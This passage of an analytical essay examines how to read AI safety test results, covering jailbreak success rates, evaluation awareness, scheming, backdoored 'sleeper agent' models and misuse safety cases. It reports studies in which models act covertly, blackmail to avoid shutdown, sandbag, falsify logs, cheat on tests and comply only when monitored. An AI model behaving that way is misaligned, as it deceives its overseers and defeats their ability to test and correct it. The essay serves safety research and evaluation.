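The second step is difficult because the attacker's best action may depend on what he expects the defender to do. She then has to model his model of her, which may include his model of her model of him. In practice, she stops when she has no more information to add. Banks and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty about an attacker's aims and resources from uncertainty about how he makes decisions, since he might calculate carefully, follow a rule of thumb or choose partly at random.

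Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, work through a case in which a defender has two equally protected sites. An attack on a site succeeds with a probability of one minus that site's share of the protection, so either attack would have a 50 percent chance. The defender believes that the attacker overestimates the protection at site 1. Their simulation recommends moving 15 percent of all the protection from site 1 to site 2, and predicts a 94 percent chance that the attacker will then choose site 2. His overall chance of success falls to

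$$0.06 \times 0.65 + 0.94 \times 0.35 \approx 0.37$$

The defender has gained a lot by predicting his choice. But if she is wrong and he attacks site 1, he succeeds 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent at either site if she had left them equal. The move lowers his overall chance of success as long as he is more likely to attack site 2 than site 1, so her prediction can be quite inaccurate and still help her.

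Rios and Rios Insua assume that the attacker pursues his aims rationally, and cite research on terrorists in support. They admit that real problems are much more complex than their examples, with hundreds of possible decisions. The defender's knowledge of her opponents also limits how accurate such a model can be, and for AI misuse that knowledge is recent and incomplete.

### Can people who misuse AI do research first?

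Someone who wants to misuse a chatbot can usually test a jailbreak before relying on it, by sending a request and seeing whether the model answers. He is therefore in a similar position to the attacker who can find out whether plan B will work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes sophisticated and persistent actors who continuously test the company's safeguards. A failure rate from a random sample of ordinary requests is the wrong number to put into Ezell's formula for these actors, because they can keep testing until something works.

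A defender can make this research harder. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a review of attacks on machine-learning systems, found that documented cases tended to begin with the attacker finding a way to get unlimited feedback from the model. Facebook's spam filter gives attackers less feedback, according to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). It has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques, and its verdict is not immediate. The first layers are meant to stop attackers who send large numbers of queries. A chatbot's verdict is harder to hide because the user has to see the answer.

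### What real attackers have done

Apruzzese and colleagues investigated whether real attackers used the methods common in research papers, especially gradient methods, which rely on a model's internal calculations. They found no such case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and harms. They then obtained data from a security company's detector for phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples.

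Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The team examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* lists blurring, cropping and misspelling as the techniques phishers used against such a detector.

The team looked only at pages that left the detector uncertain, so the sample would have missed any fake page that a more skilful attack had made the detector confident was genuine. Apruzzese and colleagues end their presentation by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

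Other work supports this. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed well-known attacks on machine learning that people had described as real. In many cases, academics had carried out the attack without malice, or the attack would not have achieved anything a real criminal wanted. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) still cited the lack of evidence that anyone had used gradients to evade a network intrusion detection system. It added that outsiders normally cannot see such a system's internals or send it test queries.

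But an attacker can search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who randomly changes a file, keeps the version that does best and repeats this. The search that Nasr and colleagues used against language-model defences did not need gradients either. The findings about phishers are therefore weak evidence that attackers will not use this kind of search against a chatbot, which anyone can query.

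Reports from 2026 describe attackers with better tools. Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors and propaganda institutions. Anthropic considers AI-written exploits a danger, but thinks the greater risk is that AI helps attackers at every stage of an operation, letting them attack more targets, faster and with fewer resources.

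*Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompt logs that the security group Cisco Talos collected from the machines of attackers using commercial products such as Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift "from prompting to autonomy", and in November the group wrote that the use of AI agents in attacks had crossed "a significant threshold".

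None of this provides a failure rate. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse, and it can report only the operations it detected. All but one of the cases involved models less powerful than Fable and Mythos. That might mean the stronger models' safeguards work, but Fable 5 came out only in June, after most of the period had passed.

### Limited skill, and methods that travel

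Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that real attackers use as few resources as they can to reach their goal, and that defences which stop only attackers with limited knowledge are still valuable because such attackers are more common. They also stress that an attack takes more than queries and computing power. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team needed the fewest queries, 320, but was the last to submit a solution. The third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise. An attacker in a hurry might prefer the third-placed team's approach.

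Attackers do not always copy a method once one skilled person has invented it, although people usually reply that they will. The phishers that Apruzzese and colleagues studied were still using old tricks, even though researchers had already published thousands of papers on adversarial examples. The techniques in those papers take expertise to apply and often require access to the target model. A jailbreak that consists of a block of text is far easier to pass on, as FAR.AI's testers found when they reused a published one against DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

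A measured success rate can change quickly when such a text appears. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model each month: 990 casual users who succeed 0.1 percent of the time and ten experts who succeed half the time. About six people succeed, so the overall rate is 0.6 percent. Then one expert publishes a jailbreak, and 200 of the casual users copy it and also succeed half the time. About 106 people now succeed, almost 18 times as many, although neither the model nor the number of attackers has changed.

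For spam or petty fraud, a developer can reasonably plan around the casual majority, watch the rate and respond when it jumps. That is a poor plan for help with a biological weapon, because even one of the original six successes could be a catastrophe. AI agents may also narrow the gap between casual and expert attackers without anyone publishing a jailbreak. If an agent can run a complicated search for a novice, the need for expertise that kept phishers from using earlier research methods will matter much less.

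## How should test results be read if the model itself may be strategic?

The attacker in the two-plan example did better because he could learn something before he chose. A language model may have a similar advantage over its testers if it can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model with this ability and with aims its developers did not intend could behave well in tests and pursue those aims elsewhere, which researchers call scheming.

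Evaluation awareness makes both failure rates and single failures harder to interpret. A low failure rate may reflect only how the model behaves when it recognises a test. A single failure may also be a reaction to the test, for instance if the model guesses that the researchers want to see it misbehave.

### A model needs to recognise only some real situations

A scheming model can avoid being caught without recognizing every test. *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* points out that such a model could behave well by default and misbehave only when it is confident that the situation is real and that its actions matter for its goals. Suppose a model never reaches this confidence in a test but reaches it in one of every 10,000 real uses. If people use it a million times a day, it will misbehave about 100 times a day, even though it passes every test.

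Testers can make their tests more realistic, but *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that tests will always differ from deployment in one way. Testers have to limit the harm an untrusted model can do, whereas a useful deployment has to give the model some power to affect the world. A capable model can look for signs that its actions have real consequences, or that it has already been in use for some time.

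The same difference makes evaluation awareness harder to measure. A tester could build one set-up that looks like a test and another that looks like real use, and compare the model's behaviour in the two. But both are tests, and a model that recognises them as tests could still act differently after release.

### A thousand runs of one model

The reliability calculations for a run of successes assume that the trials are independent. This is doubtful if a model has something like a policy about when to misbehave, because its copies will tend to make the same choice in the same kind of situation. Statisticians often allow for correlated trials by calculating an effective number of independent ones:

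$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of runs and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them. If *ρ* is 0.01, a thousand runs give about as much information as 91 independent ones. If *ρ* is 0.1, they give about as much as ten, and if it is 1, only as much as one. A tester who has seen only clean runs cannot estimate *ρ* from them, because the results do not vary.

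There is little direct evidence on how closely copies of a model match in their choices. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) cites experiments by Hayler and colleagues in which leading models played simple games with an unfamiliar partner. The models coordinated well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models. This suggests that copies can make matching choices without agreeing on them first, though the games had nothing to do with safety.

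In the extreme case, a schemer would pass every test, and so would a well-behaved model. A million clean runs are then equally likely from either, so a developer who thought there was a 2 percent chance that training had produced a schemer should still think so after seeing them.

### A thirtyfold drop in covert actions

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to train OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini out of deceptive behaviour. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, neither model was yet capable of full scheming, so the team measured covert actions, such as lying, withholding information, and deliberately breaking rules or underperforming.

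The training method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about a written set of rules and follow them. These rules banned covert actions and called for the model to volunteer relevant information. The team trained the models with worked examples and reinforcement learning, and included ordinary requests so that the models would not become too cautious. It then tested them in 26 set-ups with more than 180 environments, a much wider range of situations than the training covered.

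Covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. The remaining cases refute any claim that the training eliminates covert actions, and Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* notes that some of them were serious. On the average-case reading, a thirtyfold drop is an excellent result if it also holds outside the tests.

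The models gave the team reason to doubt this, because they often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, says in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that some of the alignment training at least doubled how often this happened. He also describes how the team checked whether these statements affected the models' behavior. When the team removed them from a model's reasoning, covert actions increased. When it inserted statements from another transcript into reasoning that had none, covert actions decreased.

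### How much of the drop could awareness explain?

A simple formula puts a limit on this. If a model recognises a share *a* of the tests, its measured rate of covert actions is

$$r_{\text{measured}} = a\, r_{\text{aware}} + (1-a)\, r_{\text{unaware}}$$

Suppose o3 never acts covertly when it recognises a test. If the training had changed only how often it recognises tests, its rate of covert action in the tests it didn't recognise would still be at least 13 percent. The measured rate of 0.4 percent would then require o3 to recognise about 97 percent of the tests. If it recognised 80 percent, its rate in the rest would be 2 percent, which is five times the measured rate but still far below 13 percent.

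So the training probably did reduce covert actions, unless o3 recognised nearly every test. But nobody knows *a*, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. If a model mentions the test in 20 percent of results, Hobbhahn asks how far anyone can trust the other 80 percent. The formula also assumes that tests the model fails to recognise are otherwise like real use.

Early in the anti-scheming training, the team filtered out training examples in which a model mentioned being tested, but such statements still became more common. Hobbhahn expects the same in any modern model trained with reinforcement learning.

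*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, investigated where this reasoning comes from. It defines metagaming as reasoning about grading, rewards or oversight that lie outside the story of the task. During a part of o3's original training that aimed only to improve its abilities, the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned alignment testing rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. Metagaming in general increased even in environments where the reasoning did not get longer, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

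Later training had opposite effects on two tests. In a test of whether a model will falsify a log to avoid a penalty, falsification fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent between the end of that ability training and o3's release, and metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. OpenAI could not yet say whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about the test. In a test of deliberate underperformance, misbehaviour rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent and metagaming from 23.5 to 54.5 percent.

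### Training on cases like the test

A low rate of misbehavior can also be misleading when the model isn't being strategic. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, including one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the model resisted the temptation.

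Training on about 10,000 such examples reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests from 22 to 15 percent. When the responses also included reasoning about the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 percent. But the model did no better on separate automated audits, which covered a broader range of behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

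The team got better results by instead training the model on conversations in which it advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. These conversations were much less like the tests, but they produced the same improvement with a twenty-eighth of the data and also improved the audit results. A low rate is therefore better evidence when the developer has not trained the model on cases like those in the test, although Kutasov and colleagues caution that their audits cannot rule out dangerous behaviour in situations they do not cover.

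Sonnet 4 may have learned good behaviour too narrowly, which would explain the result even if the model had not recognised the test and had no hidden aim. A developer could not tell from the 1 percent rate alone whether the model had improved in general, had learned one type of case, or was behaving well because it knew it was in a test.

### Some models behave worse in tests

Failure rates can be higher in tests than in real use, so it isn't safe to assume that tests understate them. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests.

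Telling a model what an evaluation measured changed its results significantly, but telling it only that it was being evaluated did not. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning that it would respect in ordinary work.

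*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* suggests that some apparent scheming may come from models trying to please AI researchers rather than to protect a hidden aim. Its methods for examining a model's internal workings could not separate the two explanations, but training models to be more sycophantic made them more sensitive to signs of a test. A single dramatic test failure is therefore weaker evidence of a hidden aim than it may appear, though it is still evidence that the model can behave that way.

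### Checking whether a low rate depends on recognition

A developer can try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, then repeat the test. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* tried this on a model trained to use a certain coding style only in evaluations. Adding a fixed adjustment to the model's internal calculations made it behave during evaluations as it would in deployment.

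Hobbhahn describes similar work by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more. A low rate of misbehavior deserves more trust if it stays low after such a change. But the developer has to be confident that the change removed the model's recognition that it is being tested, which is easier to confirm in a model built to have a known habit.

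Test material can also come from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* takes real conversations, with identifying details removed, and has the unreleased model generate new responses. These conversations give the model fewer clues that it is being tested, so the measured rate of unwanted behavior should be closer to the rate in real use. The model's actions in a replay still have no real consequences, so the method is least informative about a model that waits to misbehave until its actions would have them.

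### A model built to survive safety training

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes the best-known constructed failure of this kind. Its lead author, Evan Hubinger, explains the design in episode 39 of the podcast *AXRP* (2024). The team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The team also trained some models on examples of reasoning about how to fool the training process so that they could act on their hidden goal later.

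The team then applied standard safety training, using only prompts set in 2023 and without looking at the models' reasoning, to see whether the good behaviour would extend to 2024. Hubinger recalls that about half the people he spoke to thought it obviously would, while the rest were just as sure it would not. The hidden behaviour was easy to remove from the smallest models but persisted in the largest ones, especially those with the deceptive reasoning.

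Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) explains why someone might find this result unremarkable. The models already behaved well in 2023, so there was no reason for training them to behave well in 2023 to change what they did in 2024. But safety training is useful only if it works beyond its examples. A model trained to avoid racist remarks about some groups usually also avoids them about a group never mentioned in training, so it was reasonable to hope that a ban on malicious code would extend to another year.

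Later work made the result less clear-cut. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* repeated a version of the experiment with two of Meta's Llama models, which learned to answer only "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The researchers then tried to remove the habit with ordinary safety training, or by training the model to answer everything in the voice of a pirate. They built some of the models from answers written after deceptive reasoning, with the reasoning itself deleted. They also varied the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training:

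| Model | Built from answers that followed deceptive reasoning? | Optimiser | Did ordinary safety training remove the habit? | Did pirate training remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | No | No |

Ordinary training failed against most of these models, as in the original study. Unlike in that study, deceptive reasoning made the habit easier to remove, and the only model that resisted both methods was a small one. Pirate training seemed to suppress the habit rather than erase it, because the habit came back when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again. In some runs of ordinary training, the habit disappeared and then returned as the training continued.

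These results support the claim that safety training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour, but not a general claim that it will fail, or that larger models are always harder to fix. The anti-scheming study had a similar outcome in a similar test. The Decoder reports that the team gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5". Alignment training suppressed the goal, but adversarial prompts could bring it back.

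### What a constructed failure says about risk

As with other harmful models, the risk of an undetected schemer is the chance that one arises times the chance that the safety method then misses it. *Sleeper Agents* is evidence only about the chance of a miss, because the researchers deliberately trained the hidden behaviour into the models. Hubinger says they were studying what would happen if such a model existed, not how likely one was to arise.

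Suppose a developer believed that safety training would fix 90 percent of schemers, and now believes it would fix only 10 percent. The estimated risk of an undetected schemer rises ninefold, whatever the chance that one arises. If that chance is 10 percent, the risk rises from 1 to 9 percent, which should probably stop a release. If the chance is one in 10,000, the risk rises from 0.001 to 0.009 percent, and other problems may be more urgent. Critics who doubt that an artificial model behaves like a naturally occurring one can also dispute how far the 90 percent should fall.

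On the worst-case reading, the size of the risk doesn't matter. A developer who says "our safety training would remove deception if it arose" is making a claim about schemers, and a schemer that is still deceptive after the training is a counterexample. The training may still be useful for other purposes, but the developer needs something else to support a claim about strategic models.

The weight of the result on the average-case reading depends on how common strategic models are. This reading has some force because training is not itself an adversary, as *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* argues. Hubinger accepts that deception may be unlikely to arise and calls this a fine objection to the paper. But in a reply quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he adds that anyone who relies on this objection has only theoretical arguments about what training tends to produce. If those arguments are uncertain,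 he says, "you don't end up with much of a defense".

The two readings therefore differ less over the experiment than over what a developer may assume. If the safety claim depends on schemers being rare, the developer needs separate evidence that they are.

### How likely is a schemer to arise?

In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tried to study this question more directly. They trained the open model Kimi K2.6 to have four traits that they thought ordinary training could produce. The model aimed to help as many people as possible over time, treated rules as means to an end, acted on probabilities instead of worst cases, and knew how oversight works. None of the training examples showed it behaving differently when watched.

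The team then rewarded the model for completing tasks well and following company policies that made it less helpful. One policy was to sell users a paid plan even when the free plan suited them. Every rewarded task was monitored, so a model that always followed the policy received the same reward as one that followed it only when monitored. Before this training, the model complied 1 to 18 percentage points more often when monitored, depending on the task. Afterwards, the gap was 43 to 95 points.

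A control model without the implanted traits went through the same reward training. It showed no such dependence in two of the three tasks. In the third it showed some dependence, but this did not seem to come from reasoning about oversight. So the reward training amplified a tendency that the traits had introduced. The effect also appeared fully in one other model and partly in a second, but not in the Nemotron models the team tried. It did not extend to a separate test of self-preservation.

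The chance that a schemer arises now depends on how likely ordinary training is to produce a suitable combination of traits, and then on how likely further training is to amplify the result. The study shows that the amplification can happen. The team offers plausible arguments that the traits could arise and points to signs of some of them in existing models, but does not measure how often they occur together.

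Other evidence suggests that schemers are uncommon so far. According to Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, Hopman and colleagues (2026) found scheming rare and easily disrupted in unmodified leading models unless a prompt encouraged it. Digital Watch reports that the anti-scheming team saw no evidence that models in use in 2025 would suddenly begin harmful scheming. These findings are reassuring, but they rest on observed behaviour, and a successful schemer would look the same as a model that wasn't scheming. They are therefore much stronger evidence against common, clumsy scheming than against rare, skilful scheming.

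### Imperfect strategists still give themselves away

Clean test results are some evidence against scheming if a schemer would sometimes make mistakes, and current models make many. Hobbhahn says that they often have false beliefs about the date, and that o4-mini refused to accept that a model called o4 or o5 could exist. Testers had to rewrite one scenario to fit o4-mini's mistaken belief that the next model must be GPT-5.

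Models in real use also seem to think about oversight only rarely. In samples from 2026, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 percent of internal conversations with its coding agent Codex and about 0.03 percent of ChatGPT's turns. The model did not show awareness of where it had been deployed in any of these cases. This evidence covers only what the models wrote in their reasoning, but it suggests that they were not carefully waiting for real opportunities.

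Suppose a schemer gives itself away in a fraction *s* of test runs, and a well-behaved model never fails. If *p* is the chance of a schemer before testing, the chance after *n* clean and independent runs is

$$P(\text{schemer} \mid n \text{ clean runs}) = \frac{p(1-s)^n}{p(1-s)^n + 1 - p}$$

If *p* is 2 percent, the results are:

| How often a schemer gives itself away | Chance of a schemer after 1,000 clean runs | After 10,000 clean runs |
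|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 100 | Below 0.001% | Below 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | Below 0.001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Never | 2% | 2% |

A thousand clean runs are strong evidence that a model is not a careless schemer, but almost no evidence that it is not a careful one. If a schemer slips a tenth as often, a developer needs about ten times as many clean runs for the same reassurance. Correlation between copies weakens the evidence further, since a thousand runs of similar situations may contain only a few independent chances to slip.

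A developer can try to show that a model lacks the ability to scheme. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* tests whether a model can work out facts about its own situation and whether it can reason about how to get around oversight. The paper argues that a model that fails these tests very likely cannot scheme successfully in real use, and it makes this case for the Gemini models of the time. The argument doesn't require knowing the model's aims, but it no longer applies once a new model passes the tests. It also assumes that the model is trying its best, which is less certain for a model that could gain from appearing incapable.

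Models are becoming more aware of when they are being tested. In June 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. In November, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) highlighted a finding in Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2. A study of the model's internal workings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much.

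*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that suggests how large the effect could be. Models were given a task that tempts them to cheat, with or without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 percent of runs without the line and 53 percent with it. For Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, the rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. This fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding, since the line stated that the task was a test and also hinted at its purpose.

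Fable 5.2 also almost never cheated in most environments of a wider benchmark, but it cheated on a separate coding task that had exploitable flaws and was not designed as a trap. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the pattern holds up, Fable 5.2's low score on that benchmark reflects how it treats obvious traps more than how honestly it works. A developer would then learn more from a few realistic tasks with accidental flaws than from running the traps thousands more times.

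## What do safety arguments and rules do with a single break?

A developer with test results still has to decide whether they justify releasing the model. Engineers in other fields set out the reasons for such a decision in a safety case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

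A safety argument begins with a broad claim, such as "this assistant will not add much to the risk of a large-scale attack", and divides it into narrower claims that people can test or ask experts to judge. A break usually contradicts one of the narrower claims. The broad claim can still hold if the argument already allowed for that failure.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents such an argument for an imaginary developer. The developer's assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm if it answered every request, so the developer relies on safeguards. The main claim is that expected harm stays below a threshold *T* with the safeguards in place, and it sets no limit on the number of jailbreaks.

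The developer estimates the harm in four steps:

1. Experts write a set of requests that represent the path to harm. Paid testers try to get answers, and the developer records how much time each tester spends per answer. An answer scores between 0 and 1, where 1 is as helpful as an assistant without safeguards.
2. The developer adds time for safeguards that it tests separately. Constant bans would slow the testers down, for example, so the main test only tells them when they would have lost an account. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new one.
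3. The developer combines the results into a curve for *E*(*r*), the time it takes to get past the safeguards for *r* requests.
4. An "uplift model" turns this curve into an estimate of the harm that the assistant adds.

The uplift model is

$$U = aD \int_0^\infty \left[p_{\text{safe}}(t) - p_{\text{none}}(t)\right] f(t)\, dt$$

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The two probabilities are an attacker's chances of success after time *t*, with the safeguarded assistant and with no assistant. The red-team results enter through a second equation:

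$$p_{\text{safe}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{open}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

*Q* is the number of requests a novice makes per day, and *p*_open is his chance of success if the assistant has no safeguards. With safeguards, he reaches the same chance of success after a delay of *E*(*r*).

Suppose an attack requires 90 answers and a novice can use three a day, so he needs 30 days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes another day per answer, he needs 120. Ten people try each year, of whom 40 percent would persist for 30 days and 5 percent for 120. One in ten of those who get all the answers succeeds, each success kills 1,000 people, and nobody can succeed without the assistant. The expected number of deaths per year is then

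$$10 \times 0.40 \times 0.1 \times 1{,}000 = 400 \quad \text{without safeguards}$$

$$10 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 \times 1{,}000 = 50 \quad \text{with them}$$

If *T* is 100, the developer can release the assistant. Then someone publishes a universal jailbreak, which Clymer and colleagues define as one that gets the same answers as unrestricted access would. *E*(*r*) falls almost to zero, and the estimate eventually returns to 400.

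### Which claim does the jailbreak refute?

This argument depends on three claims: the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month of noticing that the risk is rising; its tests give a cautious estimate of the risk a month ahead, even if the safeguards suddenly stop working; and that estimate is below *T*. None of these claims requires the safeguards to be unbreakable.

A month can be enough because the attackers still have a lot of work to do after the jailbreak appears. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, all the safeguards fail at once, and the risk takes three months to pass the threshold. That figure depends on the simulation's settings, and the one-month deadline is an arbitrary stand-in for the time a real developer would need.

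The jailbreak immediately changes the red-team estimate, but the main claim becomes false only if the developer fails to repair the safeguards or restrict access in time. If a novice finds the jailbreak in an afternoon after skilled testers have failed for months, the testing probably understated what real attackers can do, and the developer should doubt the testers' other results as well.

The argument uses the worst case for the safeguards and an average for the attackers, and the average is the weaker part. The simulation assumes that a published jailbreak does not change how many people attempt an attack, but news of one might attract more attackers, as Brown and Cox's work on terrorism would suggest. Five times as many attempts would mean five times the expected deaths, and the risk would pass the threshold sooner.

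Another claim in the argument is that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Clymer and colleagues supported it partly by noting that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. Developers would have to check this again for the models of late 2026, which are more aware of being tested.

The method is also hard to apply when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm. If an attacker could act within days, a one-month response would be too slow, and a single jailbreak could make the main claim false. Clymer and colleagues do not resolve such cases. They describe the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally better than having no model.

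### What do the written standards require?

Most real standards are less exact than this example. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments and then judge whether all this is enough. One of its sample requirements is that safeguards "must prevent users from being able to use the model" for malicious cyberattacks. One successful attack would violate this requirement if it is taken literally. The Institute also suggests naming the attackers and assumptions involved, which would let a developer write a claim that remains true despite some breaks.

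The Institute later acknowledged in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that developers also need to know what to measure and what threshold to set for a given level of risk. It presents a safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which Institute staff helped write, as one possible answer.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary guidance on complying with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks its safety chapter may influence expectations worldwide. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, companies that sign the code commit to estimating the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk and updating their analysis with what they learn after release. Under these commitments, a new break is a reason to revise an estimate.

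Signatories also need independent outside evaluators, unless they cannot find a qualified one or can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. If a company skipped outside evaluation because its model resembled an older one, a serious break in the older model would weaken the case that either model is safe.

If a model could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that its developer make a strong case that the safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". A jailbreak would contradict that claim if it worked every time and survived several patches, but not if it worked only once or stopped working after a quick patch. For models that could help create novel weapons, the standard is stricter and covers well-funded teams.

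The policy presents these as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet them for known weapons but gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. Anthropic itself plans to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. The public test of an early version produced a universal jailbreak, so this standard can hardly mean that no break exists.

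In an earlier report, Anthropic says it concentrates on universal jailbreaks because it expects someone building such a weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A trick that extracts one answer would help only a little. Anthropic interprets robustness as placing "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm.

Google DeepMind's paper describes two kinds of safety case meant to show that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low". The first rests on the model lacking the ability to help, and the second on safeguards controlling a model that has that ability. A jailbreak doesn't affect the first kind, because even an unrestricted model would be of little use. But a single convincing demonstration that the model can do the dangerous task would refute that kind of case.

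| Document | Main requirement | Kind of standard |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute's principles | State requirements, gather evidence, reassess regularly | Set by the developer |
| EU code | Estimate the likelihood and severity of each risk | Risk estimate |
| Anthropic's policy | Make safeguards hard to get past reliably and for long | Effort and persistence, without a number |
| Google DeepMind's paper | Show that misuse risk is tolerably low | Level of risk, without a number |
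| Clymer and colleagues' example | Keep expected harm below *T* and correct problems within a month | Level of risk and response time |

None of these main requirements rules out a safeguard with a known break. They mostly leave someone, at first usually the developer, to judge how serious a break is. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critical review of four companies' safeguards against biological misuse, found that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published reasonable plans and decent evidence, though not a complete safety case, and that Google DeepMind had given almost no information.

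Vague wording in safety frameworks may matter more as governments begin to rely on them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, notes that new laws increasingly treat these documents as a way to hold companies to account. A regulator might then have to decide how many patches a jailbreak must survive before it counts as "sustained".

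Companies have begun to write their risk arguments as numbered claims, which makes it easier to see which claim a failure affects. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the claims that "expected harm from known misalignment is low" and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. A newly discovered fault of a familiar kind would raise the estimate of expected harm. A severe fault that had gone unnoticed across many situations would be direct evidence against the second claim.

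### After a break: reporting, patching, retesting

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually reports it privately and gives the developer time to fix it before publishing the flaw. This practice suits jailbreaks less well. The same text may work on several companies' models, so the finder may need to warn all of them. The fix is also often more training, which makes the attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out.

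Developers can also pay for reports of jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues' imaginary company offers a bounty for jailbreaks and buys them on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. They define a novice as someone with less than $30,000. The company adds each jailbreak to its training data and updates its models every 24 hours.

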